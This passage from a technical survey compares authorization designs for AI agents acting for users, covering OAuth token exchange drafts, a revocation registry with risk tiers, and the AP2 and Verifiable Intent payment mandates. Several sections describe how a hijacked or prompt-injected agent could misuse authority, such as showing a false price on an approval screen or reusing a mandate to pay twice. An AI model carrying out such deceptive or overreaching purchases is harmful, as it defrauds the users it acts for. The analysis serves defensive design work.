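The main practical argument for token exchange is that companies can add it to systems they already have. A resource server that accepts signed OAuth tokens can check the new token in much the same way, with one issuer's key. Stricter rules for matching tokens would mostly affect the authorization server. Chiradeep expects existing client programs to keep working, although the server would refuse some requests it now accepts.

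The server can also apply policy each time an agent delegates. This suits agents that discover which other agents they need only during a task. Under Liu and colleagues' draft, the server can pause a request and ask the user to approve it in a browser. They recommend this when the recipient is new to the user, the action is risky or the delegation crosses into another organisation. Niyikiza's offline tokens let an agent delegate without giving anyone else a chance to object.

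Sweeney's draft gives the server even more control. The server stores the user's access tokens, makes each call itself and returns only the result to the agent. A hijacked agent therefore can't leak the user's tokens, and under the draft, the server can stop all the agents in a chain within five seconds of the user's decision.

Sweeney's server must also check that each delegated capability is a strict subset of its parent. In mathematics, a strict subset can't equal the original set, so an agent could not pass on a task with the same authority it received. It would have to remove an operation or tighten a constraint, such as by reducing 10 permitted calls to 9. Hassan and Niyikiza both let an agent delegate equal authority.

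### What it costs

Every delegation requires a request to the authorization server, so a chain of four agents takes longer to set up than a chain of two. If the server is down, agents can't delegate, but with ordinary token exchange they can keep using tokens they already have. Sweeney's design sends every call through the server, so an outage stops those too. An agent that made 200 calls with one token would need one exchange with ordinary token exchange and 200 requests through the server with Sweeney's design.

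A central server is also a valuable target. Anyone who controls an authorization server's signing key can create tokens for any user and agent at the services that trust it. Keeping credentials away from agents also puts many users' tokens in one store, and an intruder who broke in could take them all. Credential theft therefore remains a way to attack the system, although Sweeney argues that this design eliminates it.

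Most services can't process Sweeney's delegation tokens, so the delegation server calls those services with the user's ordinary access token. The rental service would receive a valid request for Alice's account without the agent's credential or the delegation chain. It could not apply its own rules about agents and would have to leave those checks to the delegation server. Sweeney describes direct support for these tokens by resource servers as a future option.

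### Trust between organisations

These costs are easier to accept within one company than between companies. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out ten requirements for a system in which an agent from one organisation calls a service at another. The document proposes no mechanism of its own. Token exchange on its own meets few of the requirements that bear most directly on delegation chains:

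| Reece's requirement | Token exchange on its own |
|---|---|
| The verifier can confirm from the credential that no step added authority | no, because the token shows only the final scope |
| The two organisations need no prior agreement about the interaction | left to each deployment |
| The verifier needs no call to the originating organisation during the request | met by signed tokens, but not by introspection |
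| The presenter proves possession of a key | optional |
| The verifier can confirm that the user's identity stayed the same along the chain | no, it relies on the server |

Besides the delay and the loss of privacy, Reece objects that calls during a request make one company's service depend on another's. This objection applies fully to introspection and to chains that the verifier has to fetch. It applies less to ordinary token exchange, because the agent contacts the authorization server beforehand and the rental service can check the token's signature offline.

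The rental service still has to know whose signature to trust. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two authorization servers. The agent's server issues a signed grant addressed to the rental company's server, which then issues a local token. The rental service needs to trust only its own company's server, but that server has to trust the agent's server. The design carries the user's identity from one domain to the other but, as Sweeney points out, doesn't limit what each step may do.

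Liu and colleagues build on this arrangement, but give conflicting instructions for checking the records after they cross the boundary. In one passage, the resource server checks each record with the key of the authorization server that issued it. In another, the receiving server signs all the earlier records again, so the resource server needs only one key. The second approach is simpler, but the rental service then has only its own server's signature as evidence of what happened at the other company.

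Reece accepts that no technology can remove the first act of trust between strangers, and AgentPin's verifiers face the same problem. Once the service trusts the organisation's key, the organisation can use that key to vouch for a new one, so the service doesn't have to establish trust again whenever the key changes.

Even a design that met all ten requirements would show only that the agent presented a valid delegation. If the agent also has Alice's password, it can use her account without presenting the delegation. Reece leaves this problem to the people who run agents and services, who would have to keep such credentials away from agents or refuse to accept them from agents.

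### The state of the IETF work

Two IETF working groups deal with these questions, OAuth and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments). WIMSE works on how programs identify themselves across different systems. The OAuth group's new charter, from June 2026, covers authorization for automated agents that work on behalf of users, including agents that act across several organisations.

According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told a meeting on 1 June that there were already too many proposals for one person to read. He was tracking more than 70 web addresses about agents and delegation, and asked how the group should decide which drafts to take up. The IETF's OAuth session on 23 July included two presentations on what agents need and what existing standards lack (IETF, 2026).

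WIMSE held its own meeting on agents on 3 June and, by late July, was discussing whether to adopt a general framework for agent authentication and authorization. Lombardo co-wrote the framework. According to Sweeney, it identifies the need for a detailed delegation method but leaves that method to OAuth. Lombardo and Chiradeep had suggested putting guidance on mismatched tokens in a separate draft about agents acting for users. Sweeney lists that draft as having expired in February 2026.

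The documents closest to adoption cover exchanging tokens and carrying identity between organisations. Proposals for verifiable chains are at an earlier stage. One of them, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), defines six versions of a chain, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

| Document | Status | Draft expires |
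|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | published standard since January 2020 | – |
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | approved and awaiting publication in August 2026 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | individual draft, version 00, June 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | individual draft, version 01, June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Sweeney | individual draft, version 00, July 2026 | 29 January 2027 |
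| Reece | individual draft, version 02, August 2026 | 4 March 2027 |

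## The Agent Identity Protocol draft: revocation checked against a registry

*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) describes a registry that keeps a current record of which agents exist, what each may do and which are revoked. An authorization server takes part in every delegation, but with this registry, agents can sign their own grants. Before a service accepts a request, it looks up every agent in the delegation chain, so it can detect changes made after the agents signed their credentials.

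The document is an Internet-Draft by an independent author, and no working group has adopted it. According to the IETF's page for the draft, Singla published the latest version, 03, in June 2026, and it expires on 12 December. Prakash (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, and Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol*, published separate proposals under the same name in March.

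### What the registry stores

For each agent, the registry holds a public key, a list of capabilities and constraints, the agent's current status and the name of its parent (the agent or person that delegated to it). Whoever granted the capabilities signs the list, so the registry can't add a capability on its own. A company, a consortium or the user can run the registry.

The agent signs its own credentials. Each credential names the service it is for and the capabilities the agent wants to use, and includes every grant in the chain. In the car rental, the booking agent's credential would include Alice's grant to the assistant and the assistant's grant to the booking agent. The detailed limits, such as a maximum payment, are in the registry's lists.

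The rental service finds the right registry through Alice's identity document, a file that contains her public key and the registry's address. For anything above the lowest risk tier, this file must be on a web domain. Most customers don't have a domain, so another company would probably have to host the file for them.

### The validation steps

Singla gives the verifier twelve numbered steps, some with several parts. The verifier must follow them in order and stop at the first failure:

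| Step | What the verifier checks | What it needs from the registry |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | format, signature algorithm and expiry | nothing |
| 3–4 | the credential's signature | the agent's public key |
| 5 | times, audience, earlier use, version and issuer | nothing |
| 6 | maximum lifetime, and whether this is Alice's registry | the record of a joint project, if the credential names one |
| 7 | whether anyone has revoked the agent | a revocation list or live status |
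| 8 | every grant in the chain | the other agents' keys and status |
| 9 | capabilities | every agent's capability list and registration record |
| 10 | proof of possession, if required | the status of a pre-approved task, if there is one |
| 11 | mutual authentication, in the highest tier | nothing |
| 12 | accept the request | nothing |

As with AgentPin, the service has to read the agent's name before it can check the signature, and it checks the expiry time before any lookup. In step 3, it asks for the key that was valid when the agent signed the credential. The agent can therefore change keys without invalidating credentials it has already signed.

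By step 6, the verifier has already used a key from the registry. A false registry could have supplied an attacker's key, and the signature would have passed. The verifier catches this by comparing the registry's address with the one in Alice's identity document. In the lowest tier, this comparison is required only if the credential names a registry. Otherwise it is recommended.

In step 7, the verifier checks the status of the agent that presented the credential. In step 8, it does the same for every other agent in the chain, and checks that Alice hasn't withdrawn her authorization. It must get Alice's key from her identity document, never from the registry, so an intruder who controlled the registry couldn't forge a grant from her. But the intruder could replace the booking agent's key with their own and use the grants that agent already had, or report a revoked agent as active.

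In step 9, the verifier fetches the capability list of every agent in the chain and checks each list's signature and expiry. The requested capabilities must be in every grant and in the last agent's list. The verifier then compares each list with the one above it. Finally, it checks the registration records to see whether the user approved each agent through a procedure strict enough for the risk involved.

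### When a parent's list shrinks

A child agent may not hold a capability that its parent lacks, or a looser limit on one they share. The registry checks this when the child registers, and the verifier checks it again on each request in case the registry made a mistake. In the draft's example, three agents in a chain may make single payments of up to 250, 300 and 200. The verifier refuses the chain because the second agent's limit is higher than its parent's, even though the third agent's limit is lower than both.

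The verifier uses the current lists, so a change to the parent's list affects credentials that its children have already signed. Suppose the assistant may pay up to 500 euros and the booking agent up to 300. Alice then lowers the assistant's limit to 200. The limit in the booking agent's list is still 300, which is above the assistant's limit, so the rental service must refuse all the booking agent's requests, including a payment of 50 euros. A verifier that combined the limits, as in Vouchsafe, would allow payments of up to 200.

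The comparison also covers capabilities that the agent isn't using. If Alice stops the assistant from sending email, and the booking agent's list still includes email, the booking agent can't do anything until someone signs a shorter list for it. This is safe, but a small change near the top of a large group of agents could stop all of them.

Changes to a capability list take effect quickly. In the lowest tier, the verifier may reuse a parent's list for 60 seconds, and in the higher tiers it must fetch every list for each request. Replacing an agent's list with an empty one therefore takes effect sooner in the lowest tier than revoking the agent, whereas with AgentPin revocation takes effect sooner.

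Missing limits can cause the same problem as NostrAgent's empty lists. Suppose the assistant may email at most 10 people at once, the booking agent's list has no maximum, and a third agent's list has a maximum of 50. When the verifier compares the first two lists, it treats the missing maximum as inherited, so the booking agent's list passes. When it compares the next two, the missing maximum appears to count as no limit, so the third agent's list passes too. The verifier can prevent this by filling in the inherited 10 before the second comparison.

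### Three tiers of risk

A shared catalogue assigns every capability to a tier, and a credential takes the tier of its riskiest capability. Submitting a web form, for example, is in tier 2 because it can change an account or spend money. A credential for reading web pages is therefore in tier 2 if it also allows the agent to submit one form.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the verifier checks revocation | signed list | live check on every request | live check on every request |
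| Longest credential lifetime | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Proof of possession | for some capabilities | always | always |
| Mutual authentication | no | no | yes |

In tier 1, the registry publishes a signed list of revocations, which the verifier can download from any server that has a copy. The registry must update the list within 15 minutes of accepting a revocation, and each list is valid for at most 15 minutes.

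Together, these two limits might allow a delay of almost 30 minutes. Suppose the registry accepts a revocation at 14:00, issues a list without it at 14:14 and adds it at 14:15. A verifier that downloaded the 14:14 list could use it until 14:29. If every new list must include every revocation accepted so far, which may be what Singla intends, the longest delay is 15 minutes, because any list issued before 14:00 would expire by 14:15 and any later one would include the revocation.

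In tier 2, the verifier asks the registry for the agent's status on every request and must not reuse an earlier answer. Tier 3 adds mutual authentication, so the agent presents a certificate containing its identifier, whereas on an ordinary secure connection only the server presents one. The verifier also checks whether the agent's certificate has been revoked. The credential must include a signed statement of the user's identity from a company's sign-in system.

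### Full, partial and delegation-only revocation

Full revocation ends an agent permanently, so its operator has to register a new agent with a new key to replace it. Partial revocation withdraws only specified capabilities. Delegation-only revocation leaves the agent's own authority in place but cancels the authority of the agents below it. Alice could use this if the assistant had passed work to the wrong agents but was otherwise working properly. She can also withdraw her authorization from one agent or from all her agents at once.

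For the first three types, the revocation must come from the user or from an agent higher in the chain. The rental service can't revoke the booking agent, and the booking agent can't revoke itself, even if it detects that someone has stolen its key. A hijacked assistant could shut down every agent below it, but not Alice's other agents.

Full revocation reaches child agents because the verifier checks the whole chain. If Alice revokes the assistant, the registry may still list the booking agent as active, but the rental service will find the revoked assistant in the chain and refuse the request. Whoever revokes an agent can also ask the registry to revoke each of its descendants separately. The registry has 15 seconds to do this and another 45 seconds to update any copies of itself.

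The draft's tier 1 instructions cover every type of revocation except delegation-only revocation. In tier 2, the verifier must refuse a chain that depends on an agent whose delegations have been cancelled. A tier 1 verifier that followed its instructions exactly would keep accepting that agent's children, although the draft's definition is clearly meant to end their authority. Requesting a separate revocation for each descendant avoids the problem, but the registry doesn't do this by default.

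The draft treats partial revocation as an update to the agent's capability list. Any child whose own list still includes the withdrawn capability then fails the comparison with its parent and can't make any requests, even ones that don't need that capability.

### How long a thief can keep going

The time during which a thief can use a stolen credential or key is the exposure window:

E = min(D + P + C, L)

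D is the time it takes someone to detect the theft and revoke the agent, P is the time it takes the registry to publish the revocation, and C is how long a verifier may keep using older information. L is the remaining life of whatever the thief has stolen. If the verifier never checks revocation, only L limits how long the thief can use it.

For a copied credential, L is at most the credential's lifetime. But an agent in this design signs its own credentials, so anyone who steals its private key can sign new ones until the agent's grant expires. A user's grant can last from five minutes to a year. The table assumes a new credential, a new 30-day grant and the longest delay for the revocation list (P = 15 minutes and C = 15 minutes). For copied credentials, it also assumes a service that accepts the same credential repeatedly without proof of possession.

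| Stolen item | Time to detect | 5-minute credential, no revocation check | 1-hour credential, 15-minute list | 5-minute credential, live check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credential | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 31 minutes | 1 minute |
| credential | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| credential | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| private key | 10 minutes | 30 days | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
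| private key | 2 hours | 30 days | 2 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours |

A five-minute lifetime with no revocation check protects better against a copied credential than an hour-long lifetime with a revocation list. The live check helps only if someone notices the theft within five minutes. A short lifetime doesn't help against a stolen key, so the operator needs some form of revocation. If a live check reads from a copy of the registry, the times in the last column could be up to 45 seconds longer.

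A copied credential is less useful in Singla's design than the table suggests. In tiers 2 and 3, the thief also needs the agent's private key for the proof of possession. In tier 1, each service must refuse a credential it has seen before, so a copy of a used credential fails there. (The draft also tells agents to replace an hour-long credential five minutes before it expires, which is odd if each service accepts it only once.)

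Short lifetimes can replace revocation checks if the agent must get each new credential from someone else. With OAuth, an operator who discovers a theft can tell the authorization server to stop issuing tokens to that agent. If tokens last five minutes, the thief has access for at most five minutes after the theft is detected, and the rental service never has to check revocation. A parent agent could do the same by giving its children grants that last a few minutes, since it can sign new ones without asking Alice. The assistant's own grant is harder to shorten because Alice would have to approve each renewal.

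No revocation system can respond to a stolen key before someone detects the theft. The draft has an optional safeguard in which the registry revokes an agent that hasn't sent a signed message for, say, 24 hours. This would catch an agent whose server had failed, but not reliably a thief, who could sign the messages with the stolen key.

### What live checks cost

In tier 2, the verifier must fetch a fresh status and a fresh capability list for every agent in the chain, which takes 2n lookups for n agents. It also needs each agent's registration record and key, though it can reuse the key for five minutes. If each lookup takes 50 milliseconds and the verifier makes them one at a time, the fresh lookups alone add 200 milliseconds for the assistant and the booking agent, and 400 milliseconds for a chain of four. Making several lookups at once would reduce the delay.

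Every request from a child agent also requires a lookup of its parent's status. Singla recommends that registries limit key and status lookups to 200 a minute for each agent. If an assistant had 50 child agents and each made five requests a minute, services would need to look up the assistant's status 250 times a minute. An attacker could also use up the limit on purpose, and services would then have to refuse the assistant and all its children. To prevent this, the registry could give verifiers it knows a separate, higher limit.

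Outages are a bigger problem. A registry that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and during that time no service can accept a tier 2 or tier 3 request that depends on it. The draft leaves availability targets to each deployment. Tier 1 doesn't avoid the problem, because a verifier whose revocation list is valid for another ten minutes still needs capability lists that are no more than about a minute old.

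Live checks also reveal a lot about the user to the registry's operator. Each check shows the operator which agent made a request, which service received it and when. If the company that runs Alice's assistant also runs the registry, it could see that her booking agent had contacted a rental company, even if the booking agent belonged to a different company. The draft forbids registries from keeping the contents of credentials, but its privacy rules don't cover what the lookups reveal. A revocation list reveals much less, because a service downloads the same list whichever agent it is checking. Tier 1 loses part of this advantage because the service still looks up individual agents' keys and capability lists.

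A registry can optionally notify services of revocations. If it does, it must start sending each notice within five seconds and retry at least three times if the service doesn't respond. A service that subscribed to notices about its regular customers' agents could react almost as quickly as with a live check. The draft still requires the service to use the list or the live check, so in tier 2 the notices don't save any lookups.

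### Failing open and failing closed

When a verifier can't complete a revocation check, it can accept the request anyway (fail open) or reject it (fail closed). Singla's draft requires verifiers to fail closed in all three tiers, whether they lack a current revocation list, can't reach the registry or can't check the agent's certificate. An attacker who takes down the registry can stop honest agents from working but can't get a revoked agent accepted.

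Web browsers have mostly made the opposite choice. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser can ask a certificate authority whether it has revoked a website's certificate. Browsers that used OCSP generally accepted the certificate if they got no answer, because otherwise an outage at one certificate authority would have cut people off from every website that used it. But an attacker has to intercept a user's connection to use a stolen certificate, and can then usually block the OCSP request too, so the check tended to fail when it was needed.

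OCSP also let certificate authorities see which websites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, gave privacy as its main reason for closing its OCSP service in August 2025. It publishes revocation lists instead and also offers certificates that last only about six days. Several browsers now download compact sets of revocations in advance, so they don't have to query the certificate authority about each website.

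In another approach, called stapling, the website regularly fetches a signed statement of its own status and sends it with its certificate, so the browser doesn't need to contact the certificate authority. An agent could do the same with a recent statement from the registry. This wouldn't work with the live replies in the draft, because they have no signature of their own, so the rental service couldn't tell whether the agent had altered one.

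A service that deals with agents can probably fail closed more easily than a browser can, because Alice can still book the car herself if the registry is down. A service could also decide based on the possible harm, letting agents look up prices during an outage but not make bookings. The draft doesn't allow this.

### Status lists

A status list lets the verifier check one credential without telling the issuer which one it is checking. The issuer gives each credential a position in a list of bits. The credential contains the list's address and its position, and the verifier downloads the whole signed list and reads the bit at that position. With one bit per credential, a list for a million credentials takes 125 kilobytes before compression.

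*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2025) specifies such a list for JSON Web Tokens and several digital identity wallet formats. The IETF's OAuth working group has been developing the design since at least October 2023, when *OAuth Status List* (Looker, 2023) described an early version. The design is further along than any of the drafts for agent delegation chains. In June 2026, the editors who prepare IETF standards for publication were waiting for answers from its authors, according to the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026) history page. Version 21 has since reached its first edit. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) finished a similar design, Bitstring Status List, for its own credential format in May 2025.

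Status lists have the same delay as other revocation lists. They also need adjusting for agents that sign their own credentials. If the agent chose the position in the list, a thief with its key could sign a new credential that pointed to an unused position, which would not be marked as revoked. The position should therefore be in the grant, which the agent's parent signs and the thief can't alter. Asor's proposal, which gives each token in the chain its own status, works roughly this way.

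## Agent payments: checking a purchase against the buyer's signed limits

A shop checks revocation to find out whether an agent still has its user's permission. Before payment, someone also has to check that the permission covers the purchase. No single company has all the information needed for this second check. The shop knows what is in the basket, while the company that holds the user's card details knows the account and perhaps the spending limit.

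AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, splits the checks between them. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, where work on the specification continues. Mastercard developed a similar format, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced it on 5 March. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent is an adopted standard. AP2 is at version 0.2, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft numbered 0.1.

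AP2 calls its credentials mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which account. The merchant checks the checkout mandate. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details and releases a payment token for the purchase. The merchant's payment processor uses that token to collect the money through a card network and the bank that issued the card.

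AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an agent in something it reads, such as a product page. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and require all the checks to run in ordinary code, never in a language model.

### Buying while the user is away

A user might tell an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and then go to bed. For this kind of purchase, AP2 uses open mandates, which set limits, and closed mandates, which commit to one basket and one payment. The signed objects appear in this order:

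1. **Open checkout mandate.** It lists the shops and items the user allows, and contains the agent's public key. The user's key normally signs it.
2. **Open payment mandate.** It contains the price ceiling, the allowed payees, the agent's public key and a hash of the open checkout mandate. The same key signs it.
3. **Checkout.** The merchant signs the finished basket, including the prices.
4. **Closed checkout mandate.** The agent signs it. It contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout and a hash of the open checkout mandate.
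5. **Closed payment mandate.** The agent signs this too. It contains the amount, the payee, the card, the hash of the signed checkout and a hash of the open payment mandate.
6. **Receipts.** The merchant signs one for the checkout and the payment processor signs one for the payment. Each contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers.

The agent's signatures on the closed mandates are its proof of possession, because the open mandates contain the matching public key.

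The two closed mandates share one value, under different names:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(merchant's signed checkout)

This stops anyone from using a payment approved for one basket to pay for another. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), for shopping through agents, also requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signature, so the merchant can't easily deny later that it offered those goods at that price.

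Either the user or the company that provides the agent can sign the open mandates, depending on which of AP2's two trust models is used. In the first, the user signs with the key in a credential from an issuer that the merchant and the payment companies trust. In the second, the company shows the user the limits, obtains consent and signs with its own key. The second model is simpler to set up, but the signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's consent. AP2's published examples of open mandates use a key labelled as the agent provider's, so a merchant that received them would have no signature from the user.

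Verifiable Intent uses the first model and arranges the signatures in three layers. The credential provider signs the first layer, which contains the public key of the user's device and lasts about a year. The user's device signs the second, which contains the limits and the agent's public key and lasts from 24 hours to 30 days. The agent signs the third layer in two parts, one with the final payment for the card network and one with the final basket for the merchant. Both last about five minutes. A verifier that trusts the credential provider's key can check the first layer, then use the key in each layer to check the next, much as it would with Niyikiza's tokens.

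### Approving a purchase on the spot

Open mandates are unnecessary when the user is present. The merchant signs the basket first, the user reviews it, and the user's key signs both closed mandates. The agent only carries them to the merchant and the credential provider. In Verifiable Intent, this takes two layers instead of three. The user's approval lasts about 15 minutes. It contains no agent key because the agent has nothing left to decide.

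The user's approval is only as trustworthy as the screen on which they give it. AP2 calls this screen the trusted surface and doesn't allow a language model to run it. It could be part of a wallet app, a browser or the agent's own app.

In AP2's example of an approval request, an agent asks a user to approve the purchase of a rabbit for $150. The agent assembles the text for the confirmation screen and the mandates to be signed as separate objects in the request. A hijacked agent could put $15 in the text and $150 in the mandates. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying what is in the mandates, but doesn't list comparing them with the text as a step. A careful wallet would either build its screen from the mandates or refuse any request in which the text and mandates disagree.

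### What each company gets to see

Both formats support selective disclosure, which lets the agent hide parts of a signed mandate without invalidating the signature. For each item the agent may want to hide, the signer generates a random value, called a salt, and puts only a hash of the salt and the item in the signed text. To reveal the item, the agent sends it along with its salt. The verifier recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed text. A merchant who doesn't have the salt can't work out a hidden item by hashing likely guesses.

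Suppose the user allows three shoe shops. The agent reveals only the name of the shop it is buying from, so that shop sees its own name and two unexplained hashes. The shop could still count the hashes and learn that the user allowed two others. AP2 lets the trusted surface add decoy hashes to hide the number of allowed shops.

With careful disclosure, a standing purchase under AP2 would reveal the following:

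| | Basket | Allowed shops | Price ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | yes | its own name | no |
| Credential provider and card network | only a hash | this merchant | yes |
| Merchant's payment processor | only a hash | this merchant | yes, if the payment token contains the open mandate |
| Card issuer | only a hash | this merchant | yes, if the network passes on the mandates |

The last row depends on the payment network, because AP2 defines no checks for the card issuer. The issuer may receive the payment mandate or only a signal that an agent made the purchase, and it can still require further confirmation from the user.

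Hiding the spending ceiling from the merchant solves a problem with Niyikiza's chains, which show a seller how much more the customer would have paid. But AP2 lets a merchant act as its own payment processor, and a large retailer that did so could see the ceiling. Even with a separate processor, the payment token passes through the merchant, so the ceiling stays private only if the merchant can't read the token's contents.

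The credential provider could also try to find out what the user is buying by putting together a likely basket at the same shop, getting the merchant to sign it and comparing its hash with that of the user's basket. AP2 prevents this by requiring merchants to use a signature scheme that gives a different signature each time, so that identical baskets have different hashes. It names ECDSA as a suitable scheme, but some ECDSA software always produces the same signature for the same content and wouldn't prevent this.

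Hiding information can interfere with the checks. AP2's *Payment Mandate* page requires an open payment mandate's reference to match the open checkout mandate behind the order. The credential provider must evaluate every constraint in the payment mandate, but it can't evaluate this one because it doesn't receive the checkout mandate. If it applied the requirement literally, it would refuse every standing purchase. In AP2's example flow, the payment processor checks the match later.

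The hash in that reference poses a similar difficulty. In AP2's example, it equals the hash in the closed checkout mandate, which covers the open mandate and whatever the agent revealed. The example has one shop and one item, and the agent reveals both. If the user had allowed two shops and the agent hid one, the closed mandate's hash would change and no longer match the hash in the reference, which was fixed when the open mandates were signed. AP2 doesn't explain how a verifier should handle this mismatch.

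### One authorisation, five purchases

AP2's own example authorises one pair of women's size 9 gold sneakers from a shop called Demo Merchant, for at most $200. It expires after one hour. The main fields of the open payment mandate, with the shop's name revealed, are:

```json
{
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "min": 0, "max": 20000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
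      "allowed": [{ "name": "Demo Merchant" }] }
  ],
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

Amounts are in cents, so 20000 means $200. The two times are one hour apart. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the authorisation begins. The credential provider checks the signatures, the expiry, the payee and the amount, and releases a payment token. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the signatures, the expiry, the hash of the basket, its own name and the item. The processor then confirms that the token belongs to this basket.

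The table compares that purchase with four others:

| Purchase | Merchant's check | Credential provider's check |
|---|---|---|
| shoes at $199 | pass | pass, because 19,900 ≤ 20,000 |
| shoes at $210 | pass, because the checkout mandate has no ceiling | refuse, because 21,000 > 20,000 |
| discounted shoes and a pair of socks, $195 in total | refuse, because the user didn't list socks | pass, because it can't see the basket |
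| shoes at $199 from another shop | refuse, because the shop isn't on the list | refuse, because the payee isn't on the list |
| shoes at $199, 61 minutes later | refuse | refuse |

A purchase must pass both checks, so only the first goes ahead. The two shop lists protect against different things. The shop checks the checkout mandate itself, so a dishonest shop could ignore it, but the credential provider would still refuse to pay that shop. Nobody else checks the items, so if Demo Merchant accepted the basket with the socks, the payment would go through and the user would have to dispute it afterwards.

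The credential provider also relies on others to check the price, because it sees only a hash of the basket. A hijacked agent could sign a payment mandate for $199 and attach the hash of the $210 basket. The credential provider would accept it, and a later party would have to catch the mismatch. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the processor to verify that the payment token is properly scoped to the checkout, but doesn't specify how.

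An item in the basket may match more than one entry on the user's list, so the merchant's software has to check the items together. Suppose the user wants one pair of shoes in red or blue for herself and one pair in red for her sister, and the basket contains a red pair and a blue pair. If the software assigns the red pair to the user, the blue pair doesn't match what she wants for her sister. The software then has to try the other assignment, as with the paired clauses in Niyikiza's "all" constraint. AP2 suggests a standard algorithm for this, maximum flow, and requires every item on the list to have a match in the basket and vice versa.

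The merchant compares item codes and doesn't judge whether the shoes suit the user. In Verifiable Intent, too, a verifier can enforce limits on the amount and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. An instruction such as "close to the stage" is therefore enforceable only if someone turns it into a list of seats. AP2 lets a merchant that is unsure what the user wants ask the user to return and confirm. A verifier that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, which can also send the purchase back to the user.

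The expiry in the example is optional for an open mandate, but AP2 recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. AP2's rules for verifiers don't include a revocation check. They leave managing active mandates to the shopping agent's software, which is the part most exposed to attack.

### Who remembers what the agent has spent

The ceiling applies to each purchase separately. To limit the total, the user adds a budget and a recurrence rule that allows the agent to use the payment mandate again. Suppose the budget is $300. The agent has bought one pair for $199, the shop cuts the price to $150, and 20 minutes later the agent orders a second pair. The new purchase is below the ceiling, from the right shop and within the hour. But the verifier must also check that

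this purchase + all earlier purchases ≤ budget

and $199 + $150 = $349, which is more than $300. The merchant can't make this check because it never sees the budget. The credential provider can, provided that it recorded the first purchase. The card network would need its own record if it evaluates the budget as well.

If the user allows payment by card or bank account and a different credential provider handles each, each provider may be unaware of the other's payment. The agent could spend $199 through one and $150 through the other, and each provider would find the total it sees within the $300 limit. As with Hassan's write budgets, signing the limit doesn't help anyone track how much of it has been used. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) makes the same point about shared budgets in general.

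EMVCo, the chip card standards body owned by the large card networks, has proposed a shared service for this. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, the service could track a mandate's status across recurring purchases and cumulative limits, so every company involved could consult the same record. The service would also give users a place to cancel a mandate, but it would have the same outage and privacy problems as Singla's registry.

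Without a recurrence rule, the agent is supposed to use an open mandate for only one purchase, but AP2 makes the agent's own software responsible for enforcing this limit. It must not sign a second closed mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, and it must keep the receipts where the language model can't alter them. Credential providers, networks and processors may refuse a second purchase, but they don't have to. If an intruder steals the agent's key and the credential provider keeps no record, the intruder can order the $199 shoes twice and spend $398 under an authorisation for $200. This seems a weak point in a design that otherwise assumes agents are attackers, and a credential provider could fix it by recording which open mandates it has already honoured.

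Software that verifies mandates may not keep a running total yet. The vendor of FARIGATE, which checks AP2 mandates, tells customers that the product records budget and recurrence limits as evidence but doesn't enforce them, though enforcement is planned. A company that relied on FARIGATE alone wouldn't block the purchase of the second pair of shoes.

AP2's text also leaves room for arithmetic mistakes. It defines the price ceiling as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50, evidently meaning dollars. The budget can be any number, such as the 1000.00 in its example, and the definition doesn't specify cents or dollars. A verifier that read the 20000 in the sneaker example as dollars would raise the ceiling from $200 to $20,000. The limit on the number of purchases is also ambiguous, because the verifier must check that it is greater than or equal to "the current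 occurrences". If that means purchases already completed, a limit of 12 allows a thirteenth purchase.

### Checking the agent instead of the purchase

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead starts by checking whether a visitor to a merchant's website is a genuine agent from a company the merchant can trust. The agent signs its web request. The merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reported that merchants look up agents in Visa's registry of approved agents. The request also indicates whether the agent is browsing or buying, and can include details that help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment.

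This is a big improvement on identifying automated visitors by their network address and the name the software gives itself, as websites usually do, because both can be faked. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signing automated requests. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes the signed requests as time-limited and impossible to replay.

The merchant doesn't get evidence of the user's limits. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a summary by an outside project, describes three signatures, covering the agent, the customer and the payment, all made by the agent with the same private key. If an attacker hijacks an approved agent and has it order a $2,000 television, the signatures will still be valid. The merchant would have to rely on the card issuer's ordinary fraud checks.

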